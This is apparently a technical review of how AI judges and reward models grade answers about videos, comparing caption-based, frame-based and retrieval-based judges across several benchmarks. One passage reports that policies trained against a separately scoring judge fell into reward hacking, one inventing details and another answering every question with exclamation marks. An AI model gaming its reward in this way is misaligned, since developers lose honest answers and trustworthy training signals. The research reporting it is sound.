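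An alternative that used no judge did worse on this benchmark. The researchers treated the reference answer as the better one and the model's own answer as the worse one, and accuracy ended up about 3 points below the fine-tuned model's. ChatGPT's scores seem to have contributed something the reference answers alone did not, though ChatGPT again graded the answers.

### What agreement with GPT-4V can establish

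To check the labels, Zhang, Gui and colleagues compared ChatGPT, which had the caption and the reference answer, with GPT-4V, which had video frames instead. They took 200 videos from each of three sources, with one question and two answers per video. A content filter removed some, leaving 490 videos.

The scores had a correlation of 0.47, so a straight-line relation between them accounts for only about 22% of the variation. ChatGPT's average score was 2.9 and GPT-4V's was 3.5. The two models preferred the same answer in more than 70% of pairs, excluding ties. The abstract describes this as "robust alignment", but the section that reports the numbers concludes only that they "cautiously support" the method.

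If the two models agree on exactly 70% of pairs, and each pair has one better answer, their labels can be right at most 85% of the time on average, because exactly one model is right in each of the 30% of pairs where they disagree. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, each is right about 82% of the time. If they share mistakes, their accuracy could be far lower, and the rate of agreement alone can't rule that out.

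The text judge and the frame judge are likely to share mistakes. GPT-4V wrote the captions, so if it mistakes a screwdriver for a voltage tester in a caption, it may well make the same mistake when judging. It also worked from sampled frames both times. If the frames left out the breaker, neither judge would have that evidence, and both could choose the more plausible answer. The two models may also score the same wording highly, regardless of the evidence.

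The choice of pairs probably raised the agreement too. Each pair contained one answer that ChatGPT had preferred and one it had rejected, so the comparison left out pairs in which ChatGPT had no preference. Judges disagree most on close calls like those.

Most importantly, ChatGPT had written the questions and reference answers from the captions. It was told to ask only about what the caption stated or implied, so the caption nearly always contains what the judge needs. The test therefore shows roughly how well ChatGPT judges an answer when the relevant fact is in the text. It doesn't measure how often a caption of ten frames, twelve seconds apart in a two-minute video, contains the fact a viewer would ask about.

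When Zhang, Gui and colleagues published the paper at the NAACL conference in 2025, they narrowed the abstract slightly. They presented the method as feedback for open-ended conversations, whereas the 2024 abstract had emphasised detecting hallucinations. They kept the claim of robust alignment with GPT-4V.

A comparison with people who had watched the videos in full would be more convincing, especially if those people had also written the questions.

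### How omissions and errors reach the verdict

A description can fail by leaving out the deciding fact or by getting it wrong, and the second kind of failure does more damage. Extend the accuracy formula from the previous section. Let m be the share of pairs for which the text gives the deciding fact correctly, s the share for which it is silent, and e the share for which it is wrong. The judge follows the text with probability c and guesses correctly with probability g when the text is silent:

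    accuracy = m·c + s·g + e·(1 − c)

With the illustrative values m = 0.6, s = 0.3, e = 0.1, c = 0.95 and g = 0.5, accuracy is 72.5%. Deleting every wrong sentence would raise it to 77%, and correcting every one would raise it to 81.5%. A wrong sentence therefore lowers accuracy twice as much as a missing one.

Errors in the text also mislead a judge that can answer "cannot tell". Such a judge would withhold a verdict on the 30% of pairs where the text lacks the needed evidence, but not where the text is wrong, because a false sentence looks like any other evidence. About 82% of the remaining labels would be correct. The same policy left 95% correct labels with the frame-based judge in the previous section, because that example assumed that missing evidence was the main problem and that false evidence didn't occur.

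Omissions in the text also bias the judge if it treats the text as complete. The prompt that ChatGPT received in LLaVA-Hound labels the caption "Ground Truth Video Caption". If a caption of the socket repair doesn't mention the breaker, an answer that includes it appears to contain an invented detail, and can lose to a less complete and less accurate answer that matches the caption perfectly. This might be part of why ChatGPT scored answers lower than GPT-4V did, although Zhang, Gui and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4V being slightly generous.

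The harm also depends on what the answers disagree about. Joining captions in sequence preserves the order of events in different clips, which sparse frames often can't establish. But if the captioner handles each clip separately and two captions mention "a man in a blue shirt", the judge can't tell whether they describe the same man. This also makes counts across clips unreliable. And captions seldom mention what didn't happen, so to accept a claim that somebody never returned, the judge has to assume that the captioner would have reported his return.

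A developer can ask the captioner about the point in dispute, so the caption is less likely to omit it. But each question then requires another pass over the video, which uses up much of the computation saved by judging from text.

### Replacing the narrative-trained reward model

Shi and colleagues wanted to replace the specialised reward model, which they consider an expensive and restrictive part of VLM-RLAIF. In Oracle-RLAIF, the policy writes five answers to a question and another model, the ranker, ranks them. A ranker doesn't need to produce scores that are comparable across questions, so a developer could in principle use any model that can compare answers. In their experiment, though, they trained a ranker the same way as VLM-RLAIF's reward model, but without the caption data.

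On the short and medium-length videos of Video-MME, the resulting Oracle-RLAIF policy scored 42.4%, compared with 36.2% for the released VLM-RLAIF model and 25% for guessing. The largest gain was in temporal perception, from 49.8% to 71.0%, and the narrative was supposed to help with events over time. Oracle-RLAIF did worse in three categories: spatial reasoning (by 3.8 points), spatial perception (2.6) and information synopsis (0.9). The drop in information synopsis is too small to support a conclusion, though a narrative of the whole video should help most in that category.

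Shi and colleagues changed the training algorithm and the form of the feedback along with the captions. Any of these changes could account for the 6.2 points, so the result doesn't show that narratives do harm. A fair test would train two rankers that differ only in whether they had narratives.

Shi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing VLM-RLAIF. When they retrained it from the public code, it improved on the fine-tuned model by 1.3 points on MSVD-QA, one of the existing tests. Ahn and colleagues had reported a gain of 9.2 points. Shi and colleagues explain that key scripts were missing. Oracle-RLAIF beat the retrained version on three tests, but it scored below Ahn and colleagues' published VLM-RLAIF results on all three.

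Shi and colleagues suspect that the original reward model had an unfair advantage on one of those tests, ActivityNet-QA, because it had trained on captions of videos from the same dataset. If they're right, some of VLM-RLAIF's reported improvement on that test came from the reward model's familiarity with the material rather than from better judging.

The new algorithm raises a question of its own. It gives every answer a penalty δ, which depends on the ranker's order and on the policy's order, meaning how probable the policy finds each answer. With 0 as the top rank, the published formula is:

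    D(k) = log2(2 + k) / (1 + k)
    δ = 1 − D(policy's rank) / D(ranker's rank)

Training makes an answer more likely if its δ is below the group's average and less likely if it is above. In Shi and colleagues' worked example, the ranker puts an answer first. The answer's δ is 0.29 below the average if the policy also puts it first, and 0.19 above if the policy puts it last. As printed, then, the formula makes the best answer less likely when the policy undervalues it most, which is the opposite of what training should do. The experiment's code may differ from the formula, but until somebody clears this up, it is hard to say what produced the gain.

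### Text as evidence in later systems

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *VideoJudge* that judges need video input, because Qwen3 language models, which can't process video, were worse at judging answers about videos than Qwen2.5-VL vision-language models. The two families differ in more than their input, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap a detailed and accurate written account would close. It is still evidence against the assumption that skill with text makes up for missing footage.

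Much of the later work that uses text as evidence trains models to write captions, and the judge compares each new caption with an existing text. In *VidBridge-R1* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo counts how many events from a reference caption appear in the new one (recall) and how many events in the new one appear in the reference (precision). The reward combines the two because a policy could raise precision by writing less and recall by writing more. But this precision measures agreement with the reference, so a caption that correctly mentions the breaker loses precision if the reference omits it.

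*VideoCap-R1* (2025) uses a text-only judge with 72 billion parameters. One part of its reward measures whether the caption covers the people, objects and actions that the captioning model listed while reasoning about the video. This part encourages the model to use what it noticed, but can't reveal what it overlooked or imagined, because the model wrote both the list and the caption. A second scoring method extracts events from the text and measures how many the caption covers.

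By 2026, some developers were treating the reference text as incomplete. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewards tied strictly to a reference can't faithfully measure factual correctness. Its method splits a caption into single claims. A claim that matches the reference gets full credit, and one that is missing from the reference but supported by the video gets reduced credit. The true sentence about the breaker would then get some credit. The credit is reduced so that the policy can't raise its reward by piling up minor details.

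*VCap* (2026) gives the judge a reference description of the whole video and the frames from one randomly chosen segment. It instructs the judge to treat the frames as the only ground truth and to ignore parts of the description that concern the rest of the video. An error in the description then has less influence, provided that the judge follows the instruction and the frames show the point in question. VLM-RLAIF's prompt instructed the judge to consider the video and the narrative together, but didn't specify which to trust if they conflicted.

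Developers can also check the text before anyone relies on it. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a reward model receives a video and a caption and predicts whether the caption follows its instructions accurately. It is trained to answer "yes" only for captions that people rated 5, the top score. Another reward model checks critiques of captions and is trained partly on critiques with deliberately inserted errors. A filter like this could remove false sentences from a narrative, but the checking model has to see the relevant part of the video.

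Judging from text alone is still used where a person has vouched for the text. *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset for Multi-Shot Audio-Visual Video* (2026) trains a captioner that writes 20 descriptions of each clip. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares them with the experts' detailed caption without looking at the clip again. It picks one preferred description and up to three bad ones: one each for the worst visual errors, the worst audio errors, and the worst errors in timing or in matching sound to picture. Each bad description forms a preference pair with the preferred one. If the preferred description repeats a mistake in the experts' caption, that mistake can enter all three pairs.

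## The case for showing the judge frames and training it on video

A captioner writes its description before anyone knows which detail two answers will differ on. For the socket repair, it might write "she prepares the outlet and fits a new socket", which is accurate but doesn't help a judge decide whether she cut the power. Frames keep details that the caption omits. If the sampled frames include the breaker, the judge can look for it when an answer mentions it.

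Showing the judge frames may not be enough. Most of the open-weight models that Wei and colleagues tested picked the better of two answers about a video less than 55% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of preference data about video, so they want to train the judge on preference pairs about videos to teach it to use the frames it receives. A judge might need the frames but not this training, so it makes sense to weigh the evidence for each separately.

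### Frames compared with descriptions

Waheed and colleagues had judges rate answers about videos on a scale of 1 to 5, and concluded that judges need video input. The text-only judges were Qwen3 language models working from detailed descriptions of the videos by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The other judges received one frame per second, up to 180 per video. In the table, rank correlation measures how well a judge's ratings reproduce the intended order of the answers, with 1 as a perfect match. Pairwise superiority measures how often a judge rates a correct answer above a wrong one.

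| Judge | Input | Rank correlation, VideoJudgeVCG | Pairwise superiority, LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | description | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | description | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | frames | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| VideoJudge-7B | frames | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | frames | 0.76 | 0.71 |

These results support showing the judge frames on VideoJudgeVCG, where no text-only judge exceeded 0.66. On LongVideoBench, however, both text-only judges in the table did better than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model with frames. One of them, Qwen3-4B, matched VideoJudge-7B, which Waheed and colleagues trained for the task.

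The most useful comparison is with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, because it also wrote the descriptions. It scored 0.71 on LongVideoBench when judging from frames, and a much smaller language model scored 0.67 when judging from those descriptions. The descriptions seem to have kept most of the information the large model could use. But the small judges depend on a 72-billion-parameter model to write the descriptions, and Waheed and colleagues point out that the compute this takes should be included in the total.

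Half of the LongVideoBench clips in this test lasted under 17 seconds, and all were shorter than five minutes. A 17-second clip contains far less for a description to leave out than an hour-long video does, so the result can't show that text would still work on long videos.

VideoJudge-7B mixes the two approaches. Its training data started from 25,000 questions, each with a reference answer that counted as a 5. A generator model wrote four worse answers to each question, meant to deserve ratings from 4 down to 1. An evaluator model then rated them, and the generator rewrote any answer whose rating missed the target. The published prompts give both models a written description of the video to use as the factual basis. VideoJudge-7B is given frames when it judges, but it learned from ratings that depended on text, and any omissions in that text could have affected them.

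The training still helped the judge match human preferences. On VideoAutoArena, a set of human choices between pairs of answers, the best accuracy rose from 75.3% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to 87.5% for VideoJudge-7B. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model reached 90.6%, so training brought a small judge close to a larger one. VideoJudge-7B also scored 98.6% on a test that Waheed and colleagues built with the same generator and evaluator process, but this is weaker evidence because the judge had already learned from that process's output.

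### What more frames add

If frames carry evidence the judge needs, its accuracy should rise as it gets more of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on VideoRewardBench, their set of 1,563 preference pairs. The videos are mostly short, with 60% lasting a minute or less, 6.9% more than five minutes, and none more than ten. For the categories made up mainly of closed questions, the researchers removed questions that a strong model answered correctly without the video. They then removed those that Qwen2-VL-7B, a fairly small model, answered correctly with it.

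The pairs that remained were hard for the models of 2025. The best of 28 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63.6% of the time, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.2% and the open-weight judge LLaVA-Critic-72B at 63.0%. Newer models do somewhat better. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.2% for GPT-5 when each of the five categories counts equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% by that measure in the original test.

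Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then gave six of the judges between 1 and 64 frames per video. LLaVA-Critic-72B improved the most, from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL models gained less. Skywork-VL Reward, which outputs a single score, fluctuated at low frame counts and then settled. MM-RLHF-Reward, which writes a critique before its score, fell slightly at first and then hardly changed.

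For a one-minute clip, 64 frames is about one per second, so the judge sees most of the lasting evidence and much of the brief evidence. With that many frames, LLaVA-Critic-72B was still wrong on 37% of pairs. This suggests that its c in the earlier accuracy formula, the accuracy with the evidence in view, is low, though the inference is rough because some pairs depend on style or safety rather than a visible fact. Its main result, also 63.0% accuracy, used only 32 frames, which suggests that doubling the frames to 64 added almost nothing.

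More frames also made Qwen2.5-VL-72B worse at judging the safety pairs, where its accuracy fell by 6% as the frame count rose from 2 to 64. In these pairs, the question sounds harmless but the video shows something dangerous. One question asks how to develop the device in the video, and the better answer declines to help. Extra frames ought to make the danger easier to recognise, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models struggle with large visual inputs. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it tells the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, but doesn't mention safety. A judge that sees the device more clearly might then give more credit to an answer that describes it.

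Safety pairs also hide differences between the leading judges. They make up 22.5% of the set, and LLaVA-Critic-72B got 88.0% of them right, compared with 62.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without them, Gemini's accuracy would be 63.9%, Claude's 57.5% and LLaVA-Critic-72B's 55.8%. Gemini received one frame per second, or up to 600 for the longest videos, while Claude received 20 frames and LLaVA-Critic-72B 32. Gemini's lead fits the idea that seeing more frames helps, though the models differ in many other ways.

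Repeated voting can raise a judge's accuracy about as much as extra frames. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of a single verdict, reversing the order of the answers about half the time, its accuracy rose by 10.6 points. LLaVA-Critic-72B gained about as much from 63 additional frames. Much of Claude's error must have come from unstable verdicts, which more frames wouldn't necessarily fix.

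In a similar test, Waheed and colleagues found that raising the maximum number of frames improved results only up to about 240 frames in training and about 120 in evaluation. They interpret this as diminishing returns. But they sampled one frame per second, and half of their training videos lasted less than two minutes. Raising the maximum beyond a video's length in seconds adds no frames. The plateau may therefore reflect only the length of the videos, so it doesn't show that 120 frames are enough for an hour-long video.

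### Training a judge on checked answers

VideoRewardBench was made to test judges and was too small to train on. For training, Wei and colleagues built VUP-35K, the set of about 35,000 video pairs with the answer-key labels described earlier. They took the questions from two existing training sets, Video-R1 and Video-Holmes. Two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3VL-8B each answered every question four times, writing out their reasoning before the final answer. A larger vision-language model then discarded attempts whose reasoning didn't support the final answer. The researchers also dropped questions that all eight attempts got right or all eight got wrong, and pairs whose answers differed too much in length.

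The key checks only the last line of an answer. Suppose both models guess at random on a four-option question. Eight guesses have a 90% chance of including at least one right and one wrong answer, so most such questions stay in the data. A lucky guess then becomes the chosen answer, along with whatever reasoning the model generated to reach it.

The larger model should catch some of these cases, because it has to confirm that the reasoning is based on relevant evidence from the video. But it also sees only sampled frames, so it might discard a true account of a brief event or accept a false one.

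Wei and colleagues trained two judges on these pairs, both based on Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct and limited to 180 frames. VideoDRM, the discriminative model described earlier, scores each answer separately. VideoGRM reads both answers together, writes a comparison and names the better one.

VideoGRM learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the model wrote four comparisons. A comparison scored 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise, and training made comparisons that scored above their group's average more likely. If three of the four were right, the average was 0.75, so those three became more likely and the fourth less likely. If all four reached the same verdict, the model learned nothing from the pair. A correct comparison scored 1 whether it cited the decisive frame or relied on the answers' wording.

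In both cases the researchers left the vision encoder unchanged, so training could improve how the language model uses the encoded frames but couldn't stop the encoder from losing details.

### What the scores establish

To test their judges, Wei and colleagues built the Video Understanding Reward Bench (VURB). It has 2,100 pairs on 440 videos of up to an hour, divided into general video, video reasoning and long video. Five models wrote the answers, which include reasoning and average more than 1,100 tokens. The labels again come from answer keys, but here three people also checked that the reasoning matched the final answer, and 350 of the original 2,450 pairs were dropped because of their objections.

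VideoDRM scored 63.8% overall, the highest of 18 judges, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 62.9%. The gap is about 19 pairs out of 2,100, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 came this close to a specialised judge even though service limits restricted it to 16 frames per video, less than a tenth of the maximum of 180 used to train VideoDRM.

The scoring rules also treated them differently. A judge that compares answers side by side votes eight times on each pair, with the answers in random order, and must choose the labelled answer in more than half of the votes, so a four-to-four split counts as an error. If it flipped a coin for every vote, it would split evenly 27% of the time and score 36%. VideoDRM gives each answer a fixed score, so a judge of its type would score 50% by guessing. Wei and colleagues compare all the judges with a 50% baseline, which makes the side-by-side judges look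 worse than they are.

Comparisons under the same rules are more informative. VideoDRM beat Skywork-VL Reward, another model that scores each answer separately, by 4.9 points. VideoGRM scored 59.3%, 6.9 points more than the model it started from. Training improved both judges, even if the first place over GPT-5.2 means little.

Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which GPT-5.2 overlooked an event involving a "sharp point" and chose the wrong answer, while both of their judges chose the right one. They present it as a failure to ground the verdict in the video. But GPT-5.2 received at most 16 frames, and the event may not have appeared in any of them. The case would support training only if every judge had received the same frames.

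Better judging matters to developers if it leads to better answers. On Video-Holmes, a test of complex reasoning about video, the researchers had a model write eight answers to each question and a judge select one. Accuracy was 44.67% without selection, 54.79% with VideoGRM and 63.51% with VideoDRM. These figures exclude questions where all eight answers were right or all were wrong, because selection can't affect those, so VideoDRM's gain of about 19 points would be smaller across the whole test. A perfect judge would have scored 100% on the remaining questions, so VideoDRM achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

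The judges also had an advantage on Video-Holmes, because about 4,000 of their training pairs came from its training questions. On Video-MME, a general test of video question answering, Wei and colleagues acknowledge only modest gains over choosing the most common of the eight answers, which requires no judge.

### Why long videos were not harder to judge

On VURB, 15 of the 18 judges scored higher on the long part than on the general part, although accuracy should fall on long videos if missing frames are what limits a judge. The table shows four of them.

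| Judge | Most frames per video | General video | Long video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 240 | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 62.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct | 240 | 51.3% | 57.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 12 | 50.1% | 55.6% |

The judge, InternVL-3.5-8B, received at most 12 frames from an hour-long video, or one every five minutes. If evenly spaced, those frames would capture a three-second event only 1% of the time. The judge was still more accurate on hour-long videos than on short clips, so it can't have been relying on brief events.

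The multiple-choice format can't explain the difference between the two parts, because every question in the general part is multiple choice too. The format might still raise scores overall, since a judge can work out its own answer and pick the response that agrees, and the options help it guess.

The long written reasoning is a better candidate. Each answer describes what the model that wrote it noticed in the video, and that model may have had frames that the judge lacked. The judge can favour the more specific or coherent account, in which case it is partly judging text. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a similar pattern on VideoRewardBench, where it was right on 70.7% of pairs with long descriptive answers but only 55.9% of pairs where each answer was an option or a yes or no. However, the researchers filtered only the short-answer questions for difficulty, so answer length isn't the only difference.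 The general part of VURB also has long reasoning, so this explanation works only if the reasoning helps the judge more when the video is long, for instance because a model that missed the relevant scene writes a vaguer account.

Video length may also be a poor guide to difficulty. Nearly half of the general part comes from MotionBench and MVBench, which test fine motion and changes over time, and a judge can easily misread both even at two frames per second. Twelve frames could be enough to answer a question about a character who is on screen for much of an hour-long film, but miss a two-second gesture in a short clip.

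Seed1.6 was one of the five models that wrote the answers, so self-preference could also explain its result. If it wrote more of the correct answers on long videos and tends to favor its own answers, its score there would rise without any better use of the video. Breaking down the scores by which model wrote each answer would test this. Self-preference wouldn't explain why InternVL-3.5-8B, which wrote none of the answers, shows the same pattern.

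The long part also has only 445 pairs, drawn from at most 68 videos, so a few unusually easy videos could raise many judges' scores together. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that long-video scores measure how well judges find evidence in frames. Repeating the test without the frames would settle much of this.

### Whether the training data has to be about video

The training results raise a different difficulty for the view. Wei and colleagues trained their finished judges on the video pairs in VUP-35K and on 210,000 preference pairs about still images, six times as many. They also trained each judge without the image pairs.

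| Training | General | Reasoning | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-8B-Instruct, untrained | 51.3% | 51.0% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| VideoDRM, video pairs only | 67.5% | 63.4% | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| VideoDRM, video and image pairs | 65.6% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 63.8% |
| VideoGRM, video pairs only | 54.8% | 53.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| VideoGRM, video and image pairs | 54.7% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

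Training on video pairs alone made VideoDRM much better on general video and reasoning but reduced its accuracy on long video from 57.1% to 51.7%. The actual loss is probably larger, because the untrained model was scored under the stricter voting rule. For a judge that scores answers separately, 51.7% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Adding image pairs raised accuracy on long video to 62.2%.

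VideoGRM gives a cleaner comparison with the untrained model, since both compare answers side by side under the same rule. Training on video pairs alone raised the overall score by 1.6 points but lowered the long-video score by 4.1. Adding image pairs raised the overall score by another 5.3 points, nearly all of it from reasoning and long video.

It is strange that still pictures help a judge with hour-long recordings. Wei and colleagues say that the image pairs provide complementary supervision, but this describes the result more than it explains it. One possible cause is the variety of the image pairs. Two closely related models wrote all the answers in VUP-35K, so a judge could learn to recognise their typical mistakes. The image pairs come from several collections, which might force the judge to learn something more general about how an answer relates to a picture, or about good writing.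 Alternatively, having seven times as much training data may help regardless of what the data contains.

The length of the training videos could also matter. If most of the clips in VUP-35K are short enough for 180 frames to cover at the full sampling rate, a judge trained on them rarely sees sparsely sampled video. Image pairs don't provide such examples either, since the judge always sees the whole image. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace the image pairs with an equal number of long-video pairs in one run and text-only pairs in another.

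When the model answered questions itself instead of judging answers, it gained more from training on the video pairs in VUP-35K alone than on the full mixture. Training on these pairs with the VideoGRM method raised its accuracy on Video-Holmes by 6.6%.

Other judges have learned to use frames with little or no preference data about video. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which gained the most from extra frames on VideoRewardBench, had trained on critiques of answers about images. Its smaller version scored 57.1% on that benchmark, slightly above UnifiedReward's 56.6%. The two judges are the same size and started from the same model, but UnifiedReward trained partly on video.

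Yang and colleagues provide a stronger example. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on 436,000 samples from ten preference collections, none devoted to video, and nearly half of the samples were pure text. The judge's accuracy, averaged over the categories of VideoRewardBench, was 66.3%, compared with 58.2% for the underlying model, Molmo2-4B. Wei and colleagues report 63.3% for VideoDRM and 63.9% for VideoGRM by the same measure. Molmo2-4B had already learned to process video, so the judge built on it may have needed to learn only how to compare answers.

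How much the method helps appears to depend heavily on the starting model. When Yang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL-4B, the trained judge scored 64.9%, the same as the original model.

Wei and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from judges trained only on text or images, several of which scored below 50% on VURB. Test conditions explain at least part of such failures. R1-Reward, one of those judges, averaged 38.4% across the categories of VideoRewardBench when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it, and 61.2% when Yang and colleagues did. LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 56.9% in the first of these tests and 14.7% in the second. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the verdict format or the input, not an inability to judge video. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence about which training data works best.

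### Agreement with people

The answer keys in VURB can't show which of two correct answers people would prefer. Yang and colleagues addressed this with MR²Bench-Video, which draws on about 94,000 judgments by 1,116 crowdworkers. For each judgment, a worker received a video, a question and two answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie.

The answers came from 19 models, which makes 171 possible pairs for each of the 497 questions. The 94,000 judgments average only about 1.1 per pair, so most comparisons rest on one person's opinion. These opinions sometimes formed loops, in which people preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An algorithm removed about 22% of the recorded preferences between answers, until no loops remained, and used the rest to rank the answers to 495 questions.

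In the main test, a judge has to pick the top-ranked of four answers, where guessing gives 25%. Yang and colleagues' trained judge scored 50.7%, GPT-5 50.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.3%. Picking one answer from four is much harder than comparing two, and on single pairs the trained judge agreed with the human ranking 77.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, the best answer would win all three of its comparisons 46% of the time (0.774³), close to the observed 50.7%. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the human ranking, since people often contradicted each other.

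A frame-based judge can also reduce computation by comparing several answers in one pass. Yang and colleagues' judge processes the video once, followed by all the answers, and scores each answer. With four answers to a video question, this was up to 3.9 times faster than processing the video again for each one. Joint scoring was also more accurate in a smaller training run, where the Molmo2 judge picked the best of four answers 47.1% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a version that scored answers separately. The two versions also used different losses, though these are equivalent when there are only two answers.

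VideoDRM scores answers separately, and Wei and colleagues tested it by using it to select finished answers, not to train a policy. Yang and colleagues trained policies with both a separate judge and a joint judge, which scores answers together. Training with the joint judge was stable, but two of four attempts with the separate judge ended in reward hacking. One policy began to invent more details, and the other answered every question with a string of exclamation marks.

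## The case for letting the judge search a long video

Under Wei and colleagues' limit of 180 frames, a judge would get one frame every 33 minutes from 100 hours of video. A higher limit would narrow the gaps, but they widen again as the footage gets longer. Supporters of search conclude that past a certain length no fixed set of frames is enough, and that the judge has to look for the moments the two answers disagree about.

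One way to do this is retrieval, which happens before the judge starts. An embedding model turns each short clip and the question into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Clips and texts with similar content get similar vectors, so software can rank the clips by how closely they match the question and pass the best ones to the judge. If a developer split the electrician's hour-long video into 120 thirty-second clips, the clip with the breaker should rank near the top for a question about whether she cut the power. The other way is to let the judge start with a few frames and request more while it works out its verdict.

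### A benchmark built around search

Islam and Song designed their benchmark so that a judge would have to search. They collected 457 YouTube videos in seven domains (education, drama, daily life, art, history, documentaries and podcasts), with about 100 hours per domain. They cut the videos into 30-second chunks, transcribed the speech, and computed a vector for each chunk from its transcript and up to 16 frames.

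Gemini 3 Flash then received two segments of at most 30 minutes each and wrote a question that requires both. One question connects the first digit on a 75-million-Ostmark cheque in one segment to the number of "no" votes on a scoreboard in the other. The questions identify people and things only by their surroundings, not by name. The model also wrote a correct answer to each question, averaging about 235 words, with timestamps for its claims. The researchers removed the timestamps before judging.

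The same model rewrote the correct answer four times, adding increasingly serious visual errors, such as a wrong colour, position, gesture, object or on-screen label. The correct answer is rated 5, and the rewritten ones are rated from 4 down to 1. Any two of the five answers can form a preference pair, with the higher-rated one preferred. Six of the ten possible pairs compare two wrong answers, so their labels depend on how Gemini ranked the errors.

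Each item then had to pass several checks:

1. The timestamps in the correct answer must cover between 2 and 15 minutes of footage, including at least two chunks from each segment.
2. A model must fail to answer the question from transcripts alone. The question is also rejected if two models can both answer it from memory.
3. Qwen-3.7-Plus, which receives both segments in full, must confirm that they answer the question and support the correct answer.
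4. Two language models try to rank all five answers without the video or the transcript. The set fails if both recover the intended order.
5. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranks the four wrong answers with the video and must reproduce the intended order exactly.

Each rejected item went back to Gemini with the reason, for up to six attempts. The process produced 376 questions for $352. Islam and Song then removed pairs that two small models both judged correctly and sampled 90 of the remaining pairs from each domain, 630 in total.

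The fourth check may let through pairs that are easy to judge from the wording. A set passes if a language model fails to recover the order of its answers, so it passes even when the model swaps only two neighbouring answers and ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly. Length is one clue in the wording. The longer answer is better in only 41.7% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would score about 58%.

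The fifth check also helps Qwen-3.7-Plus considerably by providing notes on the errors in each answer. The model has to confirm those errors against the footage, which is easier than finding them.

### Evenly spaced frames and retrieved frames

Each judge received 128 frames and narration, either as audio or as a transcript. In one condition, the frames were evenly spaced over the whole domain, about 47 minutes apart. In the other, the search ranked the chunks by similarity to the question and took two frames from each of the top 64, so these frames came from 32 minutes of footage out of 100 hours.

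The table shows the pairwise accuracy of ten of the 17 judges. The last two are models that other researchers had trained specifically to judge.

| Judge | Evenly spaced frames | Retrieved frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 71.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Flash | 61.7% | 67.5% |
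| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 49.2% | 59.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 49.0% | 47.8% |

Retrieval improved all 14 general-purpose judges, by 0.5 to 10.5 points. Some of these gains are small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to have improved all 14.

More surprisingly, the best judges did well without retrieval. Frames 47 minutes apart almost never show the deciding moment, yet Gemini-3.7-Flash was right 71.0% of the time. Most of its advantage over guessing must come from something else, such as the wording of the answers or general knowledge.

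The earlier accuracy formula gives a rough estimate of how often retrieval put the evidence in view. If Gemini-3.7-Flash is right 71% of the time without the evidence and would be right 93% of the time with it, doing so for one pair in five would raise its accuracy to 75.4%.

Results also varied by domain. With retrieved frames, Gemini-3.7-Flash's accuracy ranged from 68% on education to 79% on documentaries and podcasts. Qwen-3.8-Max reached 82% on daily life but only 64% on drama. Retrieval raised Qwen's accuracy on education from 59% to 76%, but lowered it on art from 78% to 73% and on drama from 68% to 64%. With only 90 pairs per domain, each figure has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, search could plausibly struggle with drama because the same people and rooms appear in episode after episode, so many chunks resemble the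 question.

All three judges trained for the purpose scored close to 50% in both conditions. Islam and Song conclude that training on short videos doesn't prepare a judge for footage of this length. But the judges' small size could also explain their scores, since general-purpose open-weight models of similar size scored between 44% and 57%. Replies without a readable verdict counted as half right, so a judge that often broke the required format would also score near 50%.

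### What the filter does to the scores

Removing the pairs that two small models both got right makes the benchmark harder, but also makes its scores more difficult to interpret. Suppose each model is right on 60% of pairs, independently of the other. The filter would remove the 36% that both get right, and each model would be right on only 37.5% of the rest. A judge with similar weaknesses would also lose accuracy, but less.

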